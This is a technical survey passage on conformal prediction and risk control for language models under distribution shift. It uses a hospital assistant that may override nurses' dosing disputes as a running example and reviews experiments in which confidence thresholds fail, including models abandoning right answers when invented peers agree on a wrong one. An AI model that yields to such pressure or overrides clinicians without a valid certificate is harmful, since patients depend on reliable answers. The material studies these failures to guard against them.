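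For disputes, weighting only helps if some calibration cases resemble disputes more than others do. If users have had no chance to dispute the calibration answers, there is no obvious way to tell which cases these are. If the hospital has recorded which answers users disputed, it can give those more weight. Barber and colleagues give a version of the bound for weights that depend on recorded information like this. Suppose all 1,000 confident answers in the example are labelled, and the hospital gives each of the 96 disputed answers a weight of 1 and each of the 904 undisputed ones a weight of 0.05. The undisputed answers then have 32% of the total weight, and the bound allows a loss of about 10 percentage points, even if the two groups differ only in their error rates. Setting the smaller weight to zero removes the loss, but the hospital is then calibrating only on disputed answers.

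### Reweighting when only the questions change

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the relation between a question and its right answer stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to restore the full coverage of 1 − α by using *likelihood ratios* as weights. The ratio w(x) is the likelihood of question x among new cases divided by its likelihood among calibration cases.

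The original proof used the fact that each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(Xᵢ). This is because the joint probability of the cases, with case i as the new one, is w(Xᵢ) times the product of their probabilities under the calibration distribution, and that product is the same whichever case is new. The rest of the proof is the same, with weights in place of counts.

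As an example, suppose that disputes involve children more often than ordinary questions do.

| Patient | Share of ordinary questions | Share of disputes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Child | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The hospital has 100 calibration cases, 80 about adults and 20 about children, and wants 90% coverage. Without weights, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which leaves nine scores above it. Suppose these nine scores, from highest to lowest, come from the following cases: child, child, adult, child, adult, child, child, adult, child.

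For a new question about a child, the total weight is 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 102.5. At most 10% of this, or 10.25, may lie above the threshold. The new question's own weight of 2.5 counts towards that limit because its score is unknown, which leaves 7.75 for calibration cases. The three highest calibration scores have a combined weight of 5.625, and adding the fourth would bring it to 8.125, which is too much. So the threshold rises to the fourth-highest score, which is the 97th smallest. The prediction sets get larger because the model did worse on questions about children, and these questions are more common among disputes.

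Weighting also makes the result vary more between calibration sets. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 10,000/156.25 = 64, so the 100 cases are worth about 64 unweighted ones. In a test on aircraft-wing data with a 90% target, a shift in the inputs reduced coverage to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios restored it to 90.8%.

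The theorem requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of question that can occur among the new cases can also occur among the calibration cases. Suppose only one ordinary question in 1,000 were about a child, and the 100 calibration cases were all about adults. The ratio for children would be 500, and a new question about a child would have 91% of the total weight. No finite threshold would qualify, so the prediction set would contain every dose. If ordinary questions were never about children, the ratio would not be finite and the theorem would not apply.

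The hospital must also know the ratios, at least up to a constant factor. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate them from a large set of unlabelled new cases. This is realistic for the topics of disputes, because counting questions about children doesn't require a pharmacist, but it is much harder for the full text of a conversation. The guarantee also holds only if the ratios are correct. Barber and colleagues point out that the method's own weights can reduce coverage even when there was no shift to correct.

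With disputes, the larger problem is the objection itself, which reweighting by topic can't correct for. If the hospital treats the objection as part of the question, the relation between question and right answer may stay the same, but ordinary questions contain no objections, so they don't overlap with disputed ones. A calibration set that includes recorded disputes avoids both problems, but every undisputed case then gets a weight of zero, so the hospital is again calibrating only on disputes.

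A variant of the weighted method for *label shift* comes closer to describing disputes. It assumes that the mix of right answers changes while the distribution of questions for each answer stays the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit it to a 2021 paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The hospital could treat "the assistant is right" and "the assistant is wrong" as the two labels. If users dispute 40% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, regardless of the topic or the model's confidence, each wrong calibration answer should count five times as much as each right one.

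The hospital would then need only one number, the ratio of the two dispute rates, and could use its ordinary labelled questions for everything else. But this works only if the ratio is the same at every confidence level, and it may well be higher for the confident answers on which the assistant would override. To check this, the hospital would need labelled disputes about high-confidence answers.

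### Adjusting the threshold after every case

The hospital could also make no assumption about future cases and correct its threshold whenever it turns out to be wrong. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the error level used in the calculation. Let αₜ be the level used for case t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

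αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target and γ is a small step size. After a miss the level falls and the next sets get larger, and after a success it rises slightly. With a target of 10%, one miss cancels nine successes.

The proof uses a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel.

1. Adding up the first T updates gives α_T₊₁ = α₁ + γ × (αT − the number of misses).
2. The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every candidate, so it can't miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
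3. The number of misses therefore can't drift far from αT. Dividing by γT shows that the average error rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for any sequence of cases, including one in which users choose their objections in response to earlier thresholds.

However, the guarantee is weak over short periods. With a target and starting level of 10% and the step size that Gibbs and Candès use, 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 disputes, the average error rate could still be 18 percentage points above the target, and the bound reaches one point only after 18,100 disputes. This is a worst case, and the method did much better in their tests on stock-market volatility. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

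A long-run average also guarantees nothing about the nurse's dispute. A system that listed every dose in nine disputes out of ten and no dose in the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage.

The same argument can limit wrong overrides. Suppose the hospital updates the level only after an override, lets errₜ record whether that override was wrong, and forbids overrides while the level is below zero. With a target and starting level of 5% and a step size of 0.005, the number of wrong overrides cannot exceed 5% of all overrides plus 11. After 1,000 overrides, at most 6.1% can have been wrong, whatever the users do. Unlike most of the other guarantees, this one limits the error rate among overrides. But if the level falls below zero, the assistant never overrides again, because only another override could raise the level.

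All of these updates need the right answer after each case. A pharmacist would have to judge one override before the assistant made the next, and a hospital with a pharmacist available that quickly could refer the dispute to the pharmacist instead. If the right answers arrive late, any errors made in the meantime are in addition to those the limit allows.

### A guarantee at every calibration size

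A hospital that keeps labelling cases will want to recalculate its threshold as they come in. Learn then Test and similar methods keep the probability of a bad threshold to at most δ for a calibration set of one fixed size. But if the hospital recalibrates every week, the probability that at least one of its thresholds is bad can be well above δ.

In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) construct thresholds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep the expected loss at or below α at every calibration size at once. Their rule picks the least cautious threshold whose average loss on the calibration set is at most α minus a safety margin. They derive the margin by tracking the average loss at one fixed threshold, the one a developer would choose if the true distribution were known. As long as that average never falls below the expected loss there by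 more than the margin, every threshold the rule picks is at least as cautious as this ideal one. The margin therefore only has to cover the error in the average loss at that one threshold, though it must do so at all calibration sizes simultaneously.

We can use the paper's formulas to compare how demanding the guarantees are for a 5% target, δ = 10% and 1,000 calibration cases.

| Guarantee | Highest error rate allowed on the calibration set |
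|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 4.9% |
| With 90% probability, at this size | 3.2% |
| With 90% probability, at every size | 2.6% |

With fewer than 111 cases, the margin exceeds 5% and the rule allows no errors, so it falls back on its most cautious threshold. The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n). Hultberg and colleagues prove that if a margin fixed in advance shrank any faster, the error rate would exceed the target at some n with probability 1.

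The guarantee requires independent cases from one distribution, or known likelihood ratios between the calibration and test distributions. These ratios may depend on the right answer as well as the question, so they could in principle describe how users select wrong answers to dispute, but the hospital would still have to know them. The loss must also be monotone, so the method can't provide the override certificate.

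A guarantee that holds at every calibration size also doesn't necessarily hold at every date. As data accumulate, the thresholds in this method can stay the same or become less cautious, but never more cautious. So if users start to object more selectively and the error rate in disputes rises, the thresholds won't tighten in response.

### When users react to the rule

A feedback-induced shift can be large. Suppose that casual objectors give up once the assistant holds firm more often, so that users now dispute 2% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 confident answers, 950 right and 50 wrong, they dispute 19 right ones and 15 wrong ones. The error rate among disputed answers is then 44%, up from 20.8%, although the model hasn't changed. Users might instead object more often to everything. Either way, a certificate based on earlier disputes no longer describes the current ones,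 because using it changed which answers users dispute.

Ordinary covariate shift assumes that the distribution of new questions does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts it with *feedback covariate shift*, in which the distribution does depend on that data. Reweighting can handle feedback covariate shift if the developer knows the dependence, for example because an algorithm chooses the next cases. A hospital can't reweight this way because it has no formula for how nurses will react to the model.

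Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, avoid the need for a formula by lowering the threshold in steps. (Predictions are *performative* when they influence what they predict.) They assume there is a safe starting threshold, at which the loss is always zero. For the hospital, this would be a threshold so high that the assistant never overrides.

1. Deploy the current threshold and collect labelled cases from users who are reacting to it.
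2. For each lower threshold, use these cases to estimate the loss it would have caused. Add a margin for sampling error, and a second margin equal to τ times the proposed reduction in the threshold.
3. Move to the lowest threshold for which the sum is at most α.
4. Stop when the steps become too small to matter.

The second margin allows for the users' reaction. Li and colleagues assume that the distribution of losses changes by at most a fixed amount, the *sensitivity*, for each unit the threshold moves. They measure this change with the Wasserstein distance, which is at least as large as the difference in average loss. If τ is at least the sensitivity, the true loss after users react is no greater than the sum in step 2. The expected loss therefore stays at or below α at every step of the procedure, with probability at least 1 − δ.

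For example, the threshold might range from 0 to 1, with a 5% target, a sampling margin of one percentage point and τ = 0.5. Even if the first batch of disputes had no wrong overrides at any threshold, the first step could lower the threshold only from 1 to 0.92, since 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.05. If the next batch had wrong overrides in 2% of disputes at the lower thresholds, the second step could lower it to 0.88. A sampling margin that small would require several thousand labelled disputes at each step. When there are too few data for the precision the developer requested, the procedure stays at the safe threshold and the assistant never overrides.

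Li and colleagues say that the sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest judging its size from knowledge of the application. They tested the method on credit scoring with simulated reactions from applicants. Their model also assumes that behaviour depends only on the current threshold, which might not be true of a nurse who remembers being wrongly overridden last month. This method too requires a monotone loss, so it can't provide the override certificate either.

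Mahrous and Di Pietro study the *equilibrium* that repeated retraining settles into, where the deployed predictor is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces. They want the prediction sets to have the promised coverage there. Their measure of feedback, L, limits how strongly the data react to the predictor. The total variation distance between the data produced by two predictors is at most L times the distance between the predictors.

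For L ≥ 1, no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and a non-trivial prediction set in every such environment, however many cases it collects. The proof uses two environments in which a predictor gives a probability θ that the answer to some question is yes. Except near 0 and 1, the true probability is slightly higher than θ in the first environment, say by 0.001, and lower by the same amount in the second. Retraining pushes the predictor up to 99.9% in the first environment and down to 0.1% in the second. At equilibrium, the only non-trivial prediction set that gives coverage is "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. But 100 labelled cases aren't enough to reliably tell which environment one is in, and for any larger number of cases, a smaller gap makes the two just as hard to tell apart.

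The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every environment with a given L. A particular hospital with L above 1 might still get good coverage, but it could not prove this from L and a finite sample alone.

When L is below 1, guarantees are possible, but feedback magnifies errors. If the data shift by δ, the predictor changes in response, which shifts the data by a further Lδ, then L²δ, and so on, for a total of δ/(1 − L). At L = 0.9, an initial error of one percentage point can grow to ten by the time the system settles. Estimates must then be ten times as precise as they would be without feedback, which takes a hundred times as many cases because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. In general, the number of cases needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so L = 0.5 takes four times as many.

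Their remedy is to retrain and redeploy until the predictor is close to equilibrium, and then calibrate on fresh cases collected under that predictor. If it is within ε of equilibrium, coverage falls short by at most Lε. In a partly simulated credit-scoring test, coverage with a threshold based on historical data fell well below the 90% target as applicants reacted more strongly, while coverage with this procedure stayed close to the target. To apply it, the hospital would let nurses get used to the override rule before collecting the disputes used to certify it. In the meantime, the assistant would be overriding nurses without a certificate, which the gradual procedure of Li and colleagues is designed to avoid.

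Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate L for a simple lending model and for people who adjust their features to satisfy a classifier, but not for users who dispute an assistant's answers. A hospital could begin to estimate it by using different thresholds on different wards and labelling a random sample of disputes from each. Suppose the error rate among disputed answers were 20.8% at one threshold and 44% at another that was 0.1 lower. The distance between the two sets of disputes would be at least 0.23, and dividing by 0.1 shows that L would be at least 2.3. Measuring the threshold in percentage points would divide that figure by 100, so the hospital would have to measure differences between rules on the theorem's scale before comparing L with 1. Two wards would still give only a lower limit on L, while the guarantees require an upper limit that holds for every pair of rules the hospital might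 deploy.

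## Experiments in which the test questions change

In the mildest of several shift experiments, Kotte split each dataset by order instead of at random, setting the threshold on the first 60% of cases and testing it on the last 40%. The order follows publication date in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles in which the model must pick out names, and source document in the trivia set TriviaQA. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. A fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations, while one updated after every case, using a version of Gibbs and Candès's online method, missed in only one.

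Kotte also made the test set gradually harder by repeating cases with above-median loss up to three times as often. The share of configurations in which the fixed threshold missed rose from 8% to 56%, while the moving threshold's share stayed below 12%.

Without the answer rates, these counts are weak evidence for online adjustment, because a system that withholds every answer never misses a target. A harder test gives a specific reason to worry that online adjustment meets its targets by withholding too many answers.

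### Moving to another dataset

In the harder test, Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another. For names, Kotte set it on news articles and used it on social media posts or Wikipedia text. For questions, Kotte set it on trivia and used it on search-engine queries. The target was an error rate of 10% among the answers given. For names, the "error rate" is an average loss that counts both missed names and wrongly added ones. The fixed and moving thresholds each missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs. The table shows five of the runs.

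| Transfer and model | Error rate if the model answered everything | Error rate among answers, fixed threshold | Error rate among answers, moving threshold | Answer rate, moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media, Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 52% | 53% | 99% |
| News to social media, Gemma-3 4B | 49% | 0% (almost no answers) | 48% | 97% |
| News to social media, Ministral 8B | 44% | 19% | 14% | 25% |
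| News to social media, Qwen2.5 72B | 40% | 67% | no answers | 0% |
| Trivia to search queries, Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 92% |

The runs that met the target did so by answering almost nothing. Kotte attributes the failures to the abstention floor, the smallest share of cases a rule must abstain on to meet the target. The models' base error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so meeting a 10% error target required abstaining on at least a third of cases, and on more than 80% in the worst run. The floor explains why a system that answers nearly everything must miss the target, but not why the moving threshold let the 3-billion-parameter model answer 99% of cases when more than half of its answers were wrong.

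This is partly because the update targets the joint error rate, which can stay low while many of the answers given are wrong.

The update formula is a bigger problem. Kotte's system answers when its confidence score is at or above the threshold, and the printed formula lowers the threshold after an error. The system therefore answers more after an error and less after a right answer or an abstention, which is the opposite of what it should do. A rule like this tends to push the system towards answering nearly every question or almost none. The results are consistent with this, since 13 of the 16 runs had an answer rate of at least 90% or at most 25%.

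We can check this against the error limit that a correct update guarantees. The social media set has 1,287 cases, the scores run from 0 to 1, and the step size was 0.01. If the update's sign were reversed, the joint error rate would be at most about 18% by the telescoping argument for online adjustment, however hard the cases were. In the 3-billion-parameter run, it was about 52%. Kotte tried seven step sizes and got 14 misses with each, but changing the step size can't fix an update that moves in the wrong direction.

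If the code matches the printed formula, the success under temporal shift is also in doubt. When a model's error rate is below the target, the same update raises the threshold until the system stops answering, which would also produce very few misses. The comparison of 15 misses with one needs to be repeated with a corrected update and reported with the answer rates.

The fixed thresholds didn't isolate the effect of shift either. In Kotte's main experiments, no combination of model and score was certified at a 10% target for names or open questions, even when calibration and test cases came from the same dataset. A developer following the procedure would probably have had no certified threshold to transfer.

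Kotte's alternative is a monitor that is given the correct answer after every case, including those on which the system abstained. For each candidate threshold, it keeps an upper confidence bound on the average error rate of all past cases at or above that threshold. The system answers a new question only if the question meets the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target error rate. On the 16 transfers, the system answered no questions under this monitor, so it never missed the target. With a looser target of 40%, the monitor let the Ministral model answer 56% of the social media cases and stayed within the target.

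Labels on withheld cases are useful because they show when it is safe to start answering again. Kotte argues that they are essential, because an opponent can defeat a system that learns only from the answers it gives by making its first answer wrong. But the same opponent would defeat the full-feedback monitor, whose first answer could also be wrong. The monitor's proof covers the average over past cases that clear a threshold, so a sudden change can still produce errors before the bound adjusts. Collecting these labels in a hospital would require a pharmacist to settle every question, including the ones the assistant declined.

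### More hard questions in the mix

A threshold can fail after a shift much smaller than a change of dataset. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed only the mix of difficulty in ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-option school science questions. The calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while the test set was half hard, a third medium and the rest easy. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the questions answered, with 95% confidence.

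The first experiment sorted questions by the model's own confidence. A single threshold for all questions then exceeded the target in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B. This test is somewhat unfair, because a shift towards low-confidence questions is bound to disturb a threshold based on confidence. A repeat of the experiment therefore used a different model's confidence to measure difficulty.

| Model | Model that measured difficulty | Trials over target, one threshold for all | Trials over target, one threshold per difficulty level |
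|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 39% | 7% |

Not all of the failures in the third column come from the shift. Even without a shift, the single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method should allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but an exact binomial bound accounts for its size. A likelier cause is that their method tests 100 thresholds without the correction that Dong and Shinnou's algorithm also omits. Their trials also split one fixed pool in half, so a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves a test half with unusually many. The shift therefore raised the failure rate from about 10% to between 31% and 39%.

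Separate thresholds work here because the overall error rate among answers is a weighted average of the error rates in the three groups. If each group's rate is at most 10%, the overall rate is also at most 10%, whatever the mix of groups. The approach requires that the questions within each group stay the same and that the system can tell which group a new question belongs to. With an independent measure of difficulty, a second model has to score every question.

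Salem and colleagues' full method provides a guarantee that holds for all groups at once. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top and difficulty levels below. It tests each question against the threshold for its own level and then, if the question fails, against the threshold for the wider group. The method sets each wider threshold using only the cases that the narrower ones left unanswered, and it divides the allowed failure probability among all the groups.

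Models answer fewer questions when separate thresholds are combined with a hierarchy and a division of the failure probability. In a test without any shift, the answer rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 69.5% to 47.5%, and for Gemma-3-4B from 29.4% to 8.4%. The separate thresholds in the shift test lacked the hierarchy and the division of the failure probability, so these figures don't show how much those thresholds lowered the answer rate.

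Much of the abstention is unnecessary for a 10% target. Qwen3-4B gets 12.6% of the questions wrong when it answers all of them, so it needs to withhold at least 2.9% of its answers to meet the target. The hierarchical rule withheld 52%, about three quarters of which were right, and reduced the error rate among the rest to 1.8%, far below the target. Leaving the failure probability undivided raised the answer rate to 58.4%, and none of the 500 trials exceeded the target, but the guarantee no longer holds for all groups at once.

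### False claims that the calibration answers did not contain

Answers can also get worse while the questions stay the same. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Mohri and Hashimoto's method of deleting a model's least certain claims. Their models were given a reference text for each answer, as in systems that retrieve documents. The text was meant to contain enough information to answer the question, so the experiments don't cover failures of retrieval.

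One test changed the source of the calibration claims. Qwen3-4B wrote the test answers, which were biographies, solutions to mathematics problems and replies to search queries. The threshold came from either Qwen3-4B's own answers or claims written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly for mathematics and for strict targets. Some scores avoided this shortfall by deleting many true claims along with the false ones, but they did not avoid it consistently when another small model wrote the answers.

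In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the replacements and kept only those it classified as errors a model might make unprompted. The share of fully correct answers on biographies dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose.

A made-up example shows how a few false claims can make many answers incorrect. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, two of them are false replacements, and each replacement has a 30% chance of scoring above the threshold. The method then deletes both with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If 90% of answers would have been fully correct without the replacements, only about 44% are now. A single surviving false claim makes the whole answer incorrect, which puts long answers most at risk.

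One remedy is to add false claims to the calibration answers too. Chen and colleagues found that, with 25% false claims in the test answers, calibrating on answers with 10% false claims still left correctness far below the target, while using 25% or 50% brought it back up. But many more answers then came out empty, and an empty answer counts as correct. The scores could not separate false claims from true ones, so a stricter threshold deleted both. A developer who doesn't know how many false claims to expect has to choose between missing the target and deleting most of what the model wrote.

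Only replacements that looked convincing were used, so this is a stress test and doesn't show how often a deployed model makes such claims.

### What similarity weighting adds

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested how much online adjustment gains from weighting calibration cases by their similarity to the new question, which might make better use of old data. Their method gives more weight to past prompts with a similar meaning, relies on the most recent prompts when nothing similar exists, and adjusts its error level after every case. Online adjustment guarantees the long-run error rate whatever the weights are, so they looked mainly at the cases just after a shift.

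The test with the clearest shift used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored how toxic each continuation was. The prompts arrived in blocks sorted by prompt toxicity. Each method had to set a limit that the score would exceed only 10% of the time. In the first 150 cases after each shift, the score exceeded a fixed limit 14.4% of the time and the weighted method's limit 9.5% of the time. With plain online adjustment, the rate was 10.0% with a short memory of past cases and 9.3% with a long one.

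A method can also reduce violations by always setting a higher limit, but this makes more of its interventions unnecessary. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at the same average limit, weighting changed the violation rate by at most 0.55 percentage points in any setting. A published method that runs several step sizes at once did as well as weighting or better in most settings. Weighting's one advantage was that nobody had to choose how far back the memory should go, and a poor choice there worsens results by more than weighting improves them. Opoku and Banahene fixed the settings for the real model outputs before seeing the results, which makes this modest finding easier to trust.

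Their test on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, again shows that meeting the target can mean little. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. The risk score was one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the system withheld its answer whenever the limit on that score was above 0.5. Every online method met the 10% target but withheld at least 99.9% of answers. The weights could make almost no difference, because the 90th percentile of the risk score was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four broad subject areas.

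### When to refuse a certificate

Yu and Liu certified both an error limit and a minimum answer rate for cases from one source. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) does the same under covariate shift. Its procedure either returns a threshold certified to meet both requirements or refuses to certify one. The probability that it certifies a threshold that violates either requirement is at most δ.

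1. Sort questions into groups fixed in advance. Compare each group's share of the new questions with its share of the old ones to get the weights.
2. For each candidate threshold, use the weighted old cases to bound the error rate among answers, with an extra margin for errors in the weights.
3. Use the new questions to bound the answer rate. This needs no labels, because it only involves counting how many questions clear the threshold.
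4. Among the thresholds that pass both checks, choose the one with the highest certified answer rate. If none passes, refuse.

A refusal doesn't prove that the requirements are impossible to meet, since the hospital may just have too few labelled cases. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the answer rate the hospital demands and the highest rate the error limit allows. If the highest possible rate is 60%, demanding 55% takes roughly four times as many cases as demanding 50%. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the number of cases needed grew almost exactly this way.

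They also checked the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings. It certified 583 of them with the true weights, but only eight with estimated weights, which are all a hospital would have. Neither version produced a violation, but a procedure that always refuses to certify wouldn't either, so the low count with estimated weights is more informative than the lack of violations. One of the comparison methods without a formal guarantee, which plugged in its estimates, failed by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings.

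In a test on real data, where the old questions were about Wikipedia passages (the SQuAD dataset) and the new ones about news articles (NewsQA), the procedure did not issue a certificate. It reached this result without using any labels from the news questions, so a developer can learn that old data won't support a certificate before paying anyone to label new cases. A later analysis suggested that the required answer rate was out of reach at every error limit tested, so collecting more labels would probably not have helped.

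### Labelling new cases instead

A few labels from the new source can help more than reweighting the old cases. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and applied it to the easier ARC Challenge. The threshold was too strict, so the model answered only 28.8% of questions, compared with 69.5% when the calibration and test sets both came from ARC. Reweighting the old cases raised this to about 38%. The table gives the answer rate when they calibrated only on new cases.

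| Labelled new questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

With 25 labels the rule couldn't certify anything, because it needs at least 29 error-free answers. With 100 labels it already did much better than reweighting. Pooling the old cases with the new ones gave a worse result, 41.7% with 500 new labels, because most of the pooled cases still came from the harder benchmark.

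When the mix of groups changes and the system can recognise the groups, separate thresholds for each group are the easier fix because they need no labels from the new period. Online adjustment suits gradual change if the correct answers become available quickly, though Opoku and Banahene provide better evidence for it than Kotte does. Neither method helps much when the model is bad at the new questions. The only choices then are to withhold most answers, accept a looser target or use a better model.

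### From small models to current systems

The models that wrote the answers in these shift tests had 14 billion parameters or fewer, except for Kotte's 72-billion-parameter model, and none was near the frontier in 2026. Current systems should make fewer errors on the same questions, which would lower the abstention floor. Within the Qwen2.5 family, increasing the model size from 3 to 72 billion parameters lowered the base error rate by 18 percentage points on news articles, but only by 13, from 53% to 40%, on social media posts. Some of the remaining errors may be due to strict grading. For open questions, Kotte counts an answer as wrong unless it matches the reference exactly, so even an excellent model would have a base error rate well above zero.

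The violation rates in these studies are therefore poor estimates for a current system. But a threshold can still fail under shift even when the model has a lower error rate, because people also set stricter targets for better models. If a model is wrong on 0.5% of easy questions and 4% of hard ones, increasing the share of hard questions from 10% to 50% raises its error rate from 0.85% to 2.25%, which breaks a 1% target as the changes above broke a 10% one.

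Salem and colleagues kept the ARC questions and Qwen3-4B the same and changed only the prompt. This is a *score-mechanism shift*, in which the surrounding context changes the score the model gives to the same question. With the default prompt, which was used to set the threshold, the model answered 86.9% of the questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. A more formal wording made almost no difference. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and the same threshold, the model answered 67.4% and got 20.3% of those wrong, twice the target error rate. This is one of the smallest experiments, but it may be the most relevant to current assistants, because many of them reason at length before they answer.

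Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning making the model less certain. Lower certainty alone would only make the system abstain more, but the error rate among answers nearly tripled, so high confidence must also have become a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Recalibrating with the reasoning prompt brought the error rate down to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell to 36.0%. A hospital would need to recalibrate whenever its supplier changed the prompt, even if the nurses kept asking the same questions.

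## Experiments in which the question stays and someone disagrees

A user's objection also changes the context, so it can cause a score-mechanism shift while the question stays the same. In the first section's example, the hospital's threshold kept every dose to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.07. Before the nurse objected, the model gave 250 mg a probability of 0.81 and 500 mg 0.12, so the prediction set contained both. Suppose 250 mg is right, and after she writes "No, it's 500 mg" the model gives 500 mg 0.91 and 250 mg 0.06. The set now contains only 500 mg, so it excludes the right answer, although neither the threshold nor the right answer has changed. With only one dose in the set, the system also looks more certain than it did before.

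A score-mechanism shift changes the score within a given case. Users also choose which answers to dispute, which changes the set of cases the threshold is applied to. Real disputes involve both changes, but most of the experiments below isolate the change in score because the researchers challenge the model's answers whether they are right or wrong.

### Six peers who agree on a wrong answer

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured how much coverage falls under such a shift. The disagreement comes from invented messages by other language models.

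1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question on its own and record the probability it gives to each option.
2. Use half of the questions to set a split conformal threshold on these probabilities.
3. Ask the other half again with six added lines, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)".
4. Count how often the right answer still clears the threshold.

The four main models are open-weight and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions come from ARC Challenge and from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The table gives average coverage over three sets of invented messages, each with 2,000 random splits of the questions.

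| What the model sees | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Six peers who agree on a wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Six peers who disagree with each other | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Six peers who agree on the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

At a 99% target, coverage did not fall, but only because the prediction sets contained nearly every option. Giving one of the six peers a title such as "lab supervisor" made little difference. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, peers who agreed on a wrong answer lowered coverage to 69.8%.

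The fall in coverage in the second row is larger than it may look. Three of the four models often gave the right answer a probability below 0.1% even when they answered alone, so the threshold they shared kept any option with a probability of at least 0.04%. A question lost its coverage only when the peers pushed the right answer's probability below 0.04%.

The shared threshold also hid differences between models. With a separate threshold for each model and a 90% target, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone, but the peers lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. A developer could not have predicted this difference from either model's accuracy or confidence. The best predictor was how often a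 model changed its answer under pressure, which a developer can measure before deployment. However, a ranking of six models is weak evidence.

### Which questions lose their coverage

The loss of coverage has a simple exact formula in terms of s₀, the right answer's nonconformity score when the model answers alone, s₁, the same answer's score when someone disagrees with the model, and q, the threshold.

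1. Coverage alone is the share of questions with s₀ ≤ q. Some of these also have s₁ ≤ q, and the rest have s₁ > q. The second group has moved *out*.
2. Coverage under pressure is the share with s₁ ≤ q. Some of these also had s₀ ≤ q, and the rest had s₀ > q. The second group has moved *in*.
3. The questions covered both times appear in both totals, so they cancel. The loss of coverage is the share that moved out minus the share that moved in.

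The net loss is the share of questions that moved out minus the share that moved in, so calculating it requires no assumption about how the scores move. In the first of the three runs, 19.8% of all questions moved out and 3.2% moved in, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points, matching the measured loss. The net figure therefore understates how many questions the peers affected. Hu and Su describe the 19.8% as a share of covered questions, but the subtraction works only if both percentages are shares of all questions.

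Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one combined predictor with its own threshold. They then sorted the questions by the probability this predictor assigned to the right answer when no peers were present, to see which ones accounted for the loss.

| Questions, from lowest to highest probability of the right answer | Coverage alone | Coverage under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
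| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |
| All questions | 90.1% | 75.7% |

The second row shows the band just above the threshold, where a small drop in probability is enough to remove the right answer. Coverage there fell by 40 points, compared with 14 points overall. Someone who deliberately targeted these questions could therefore greatly reduce coverage on them without changing the average much.

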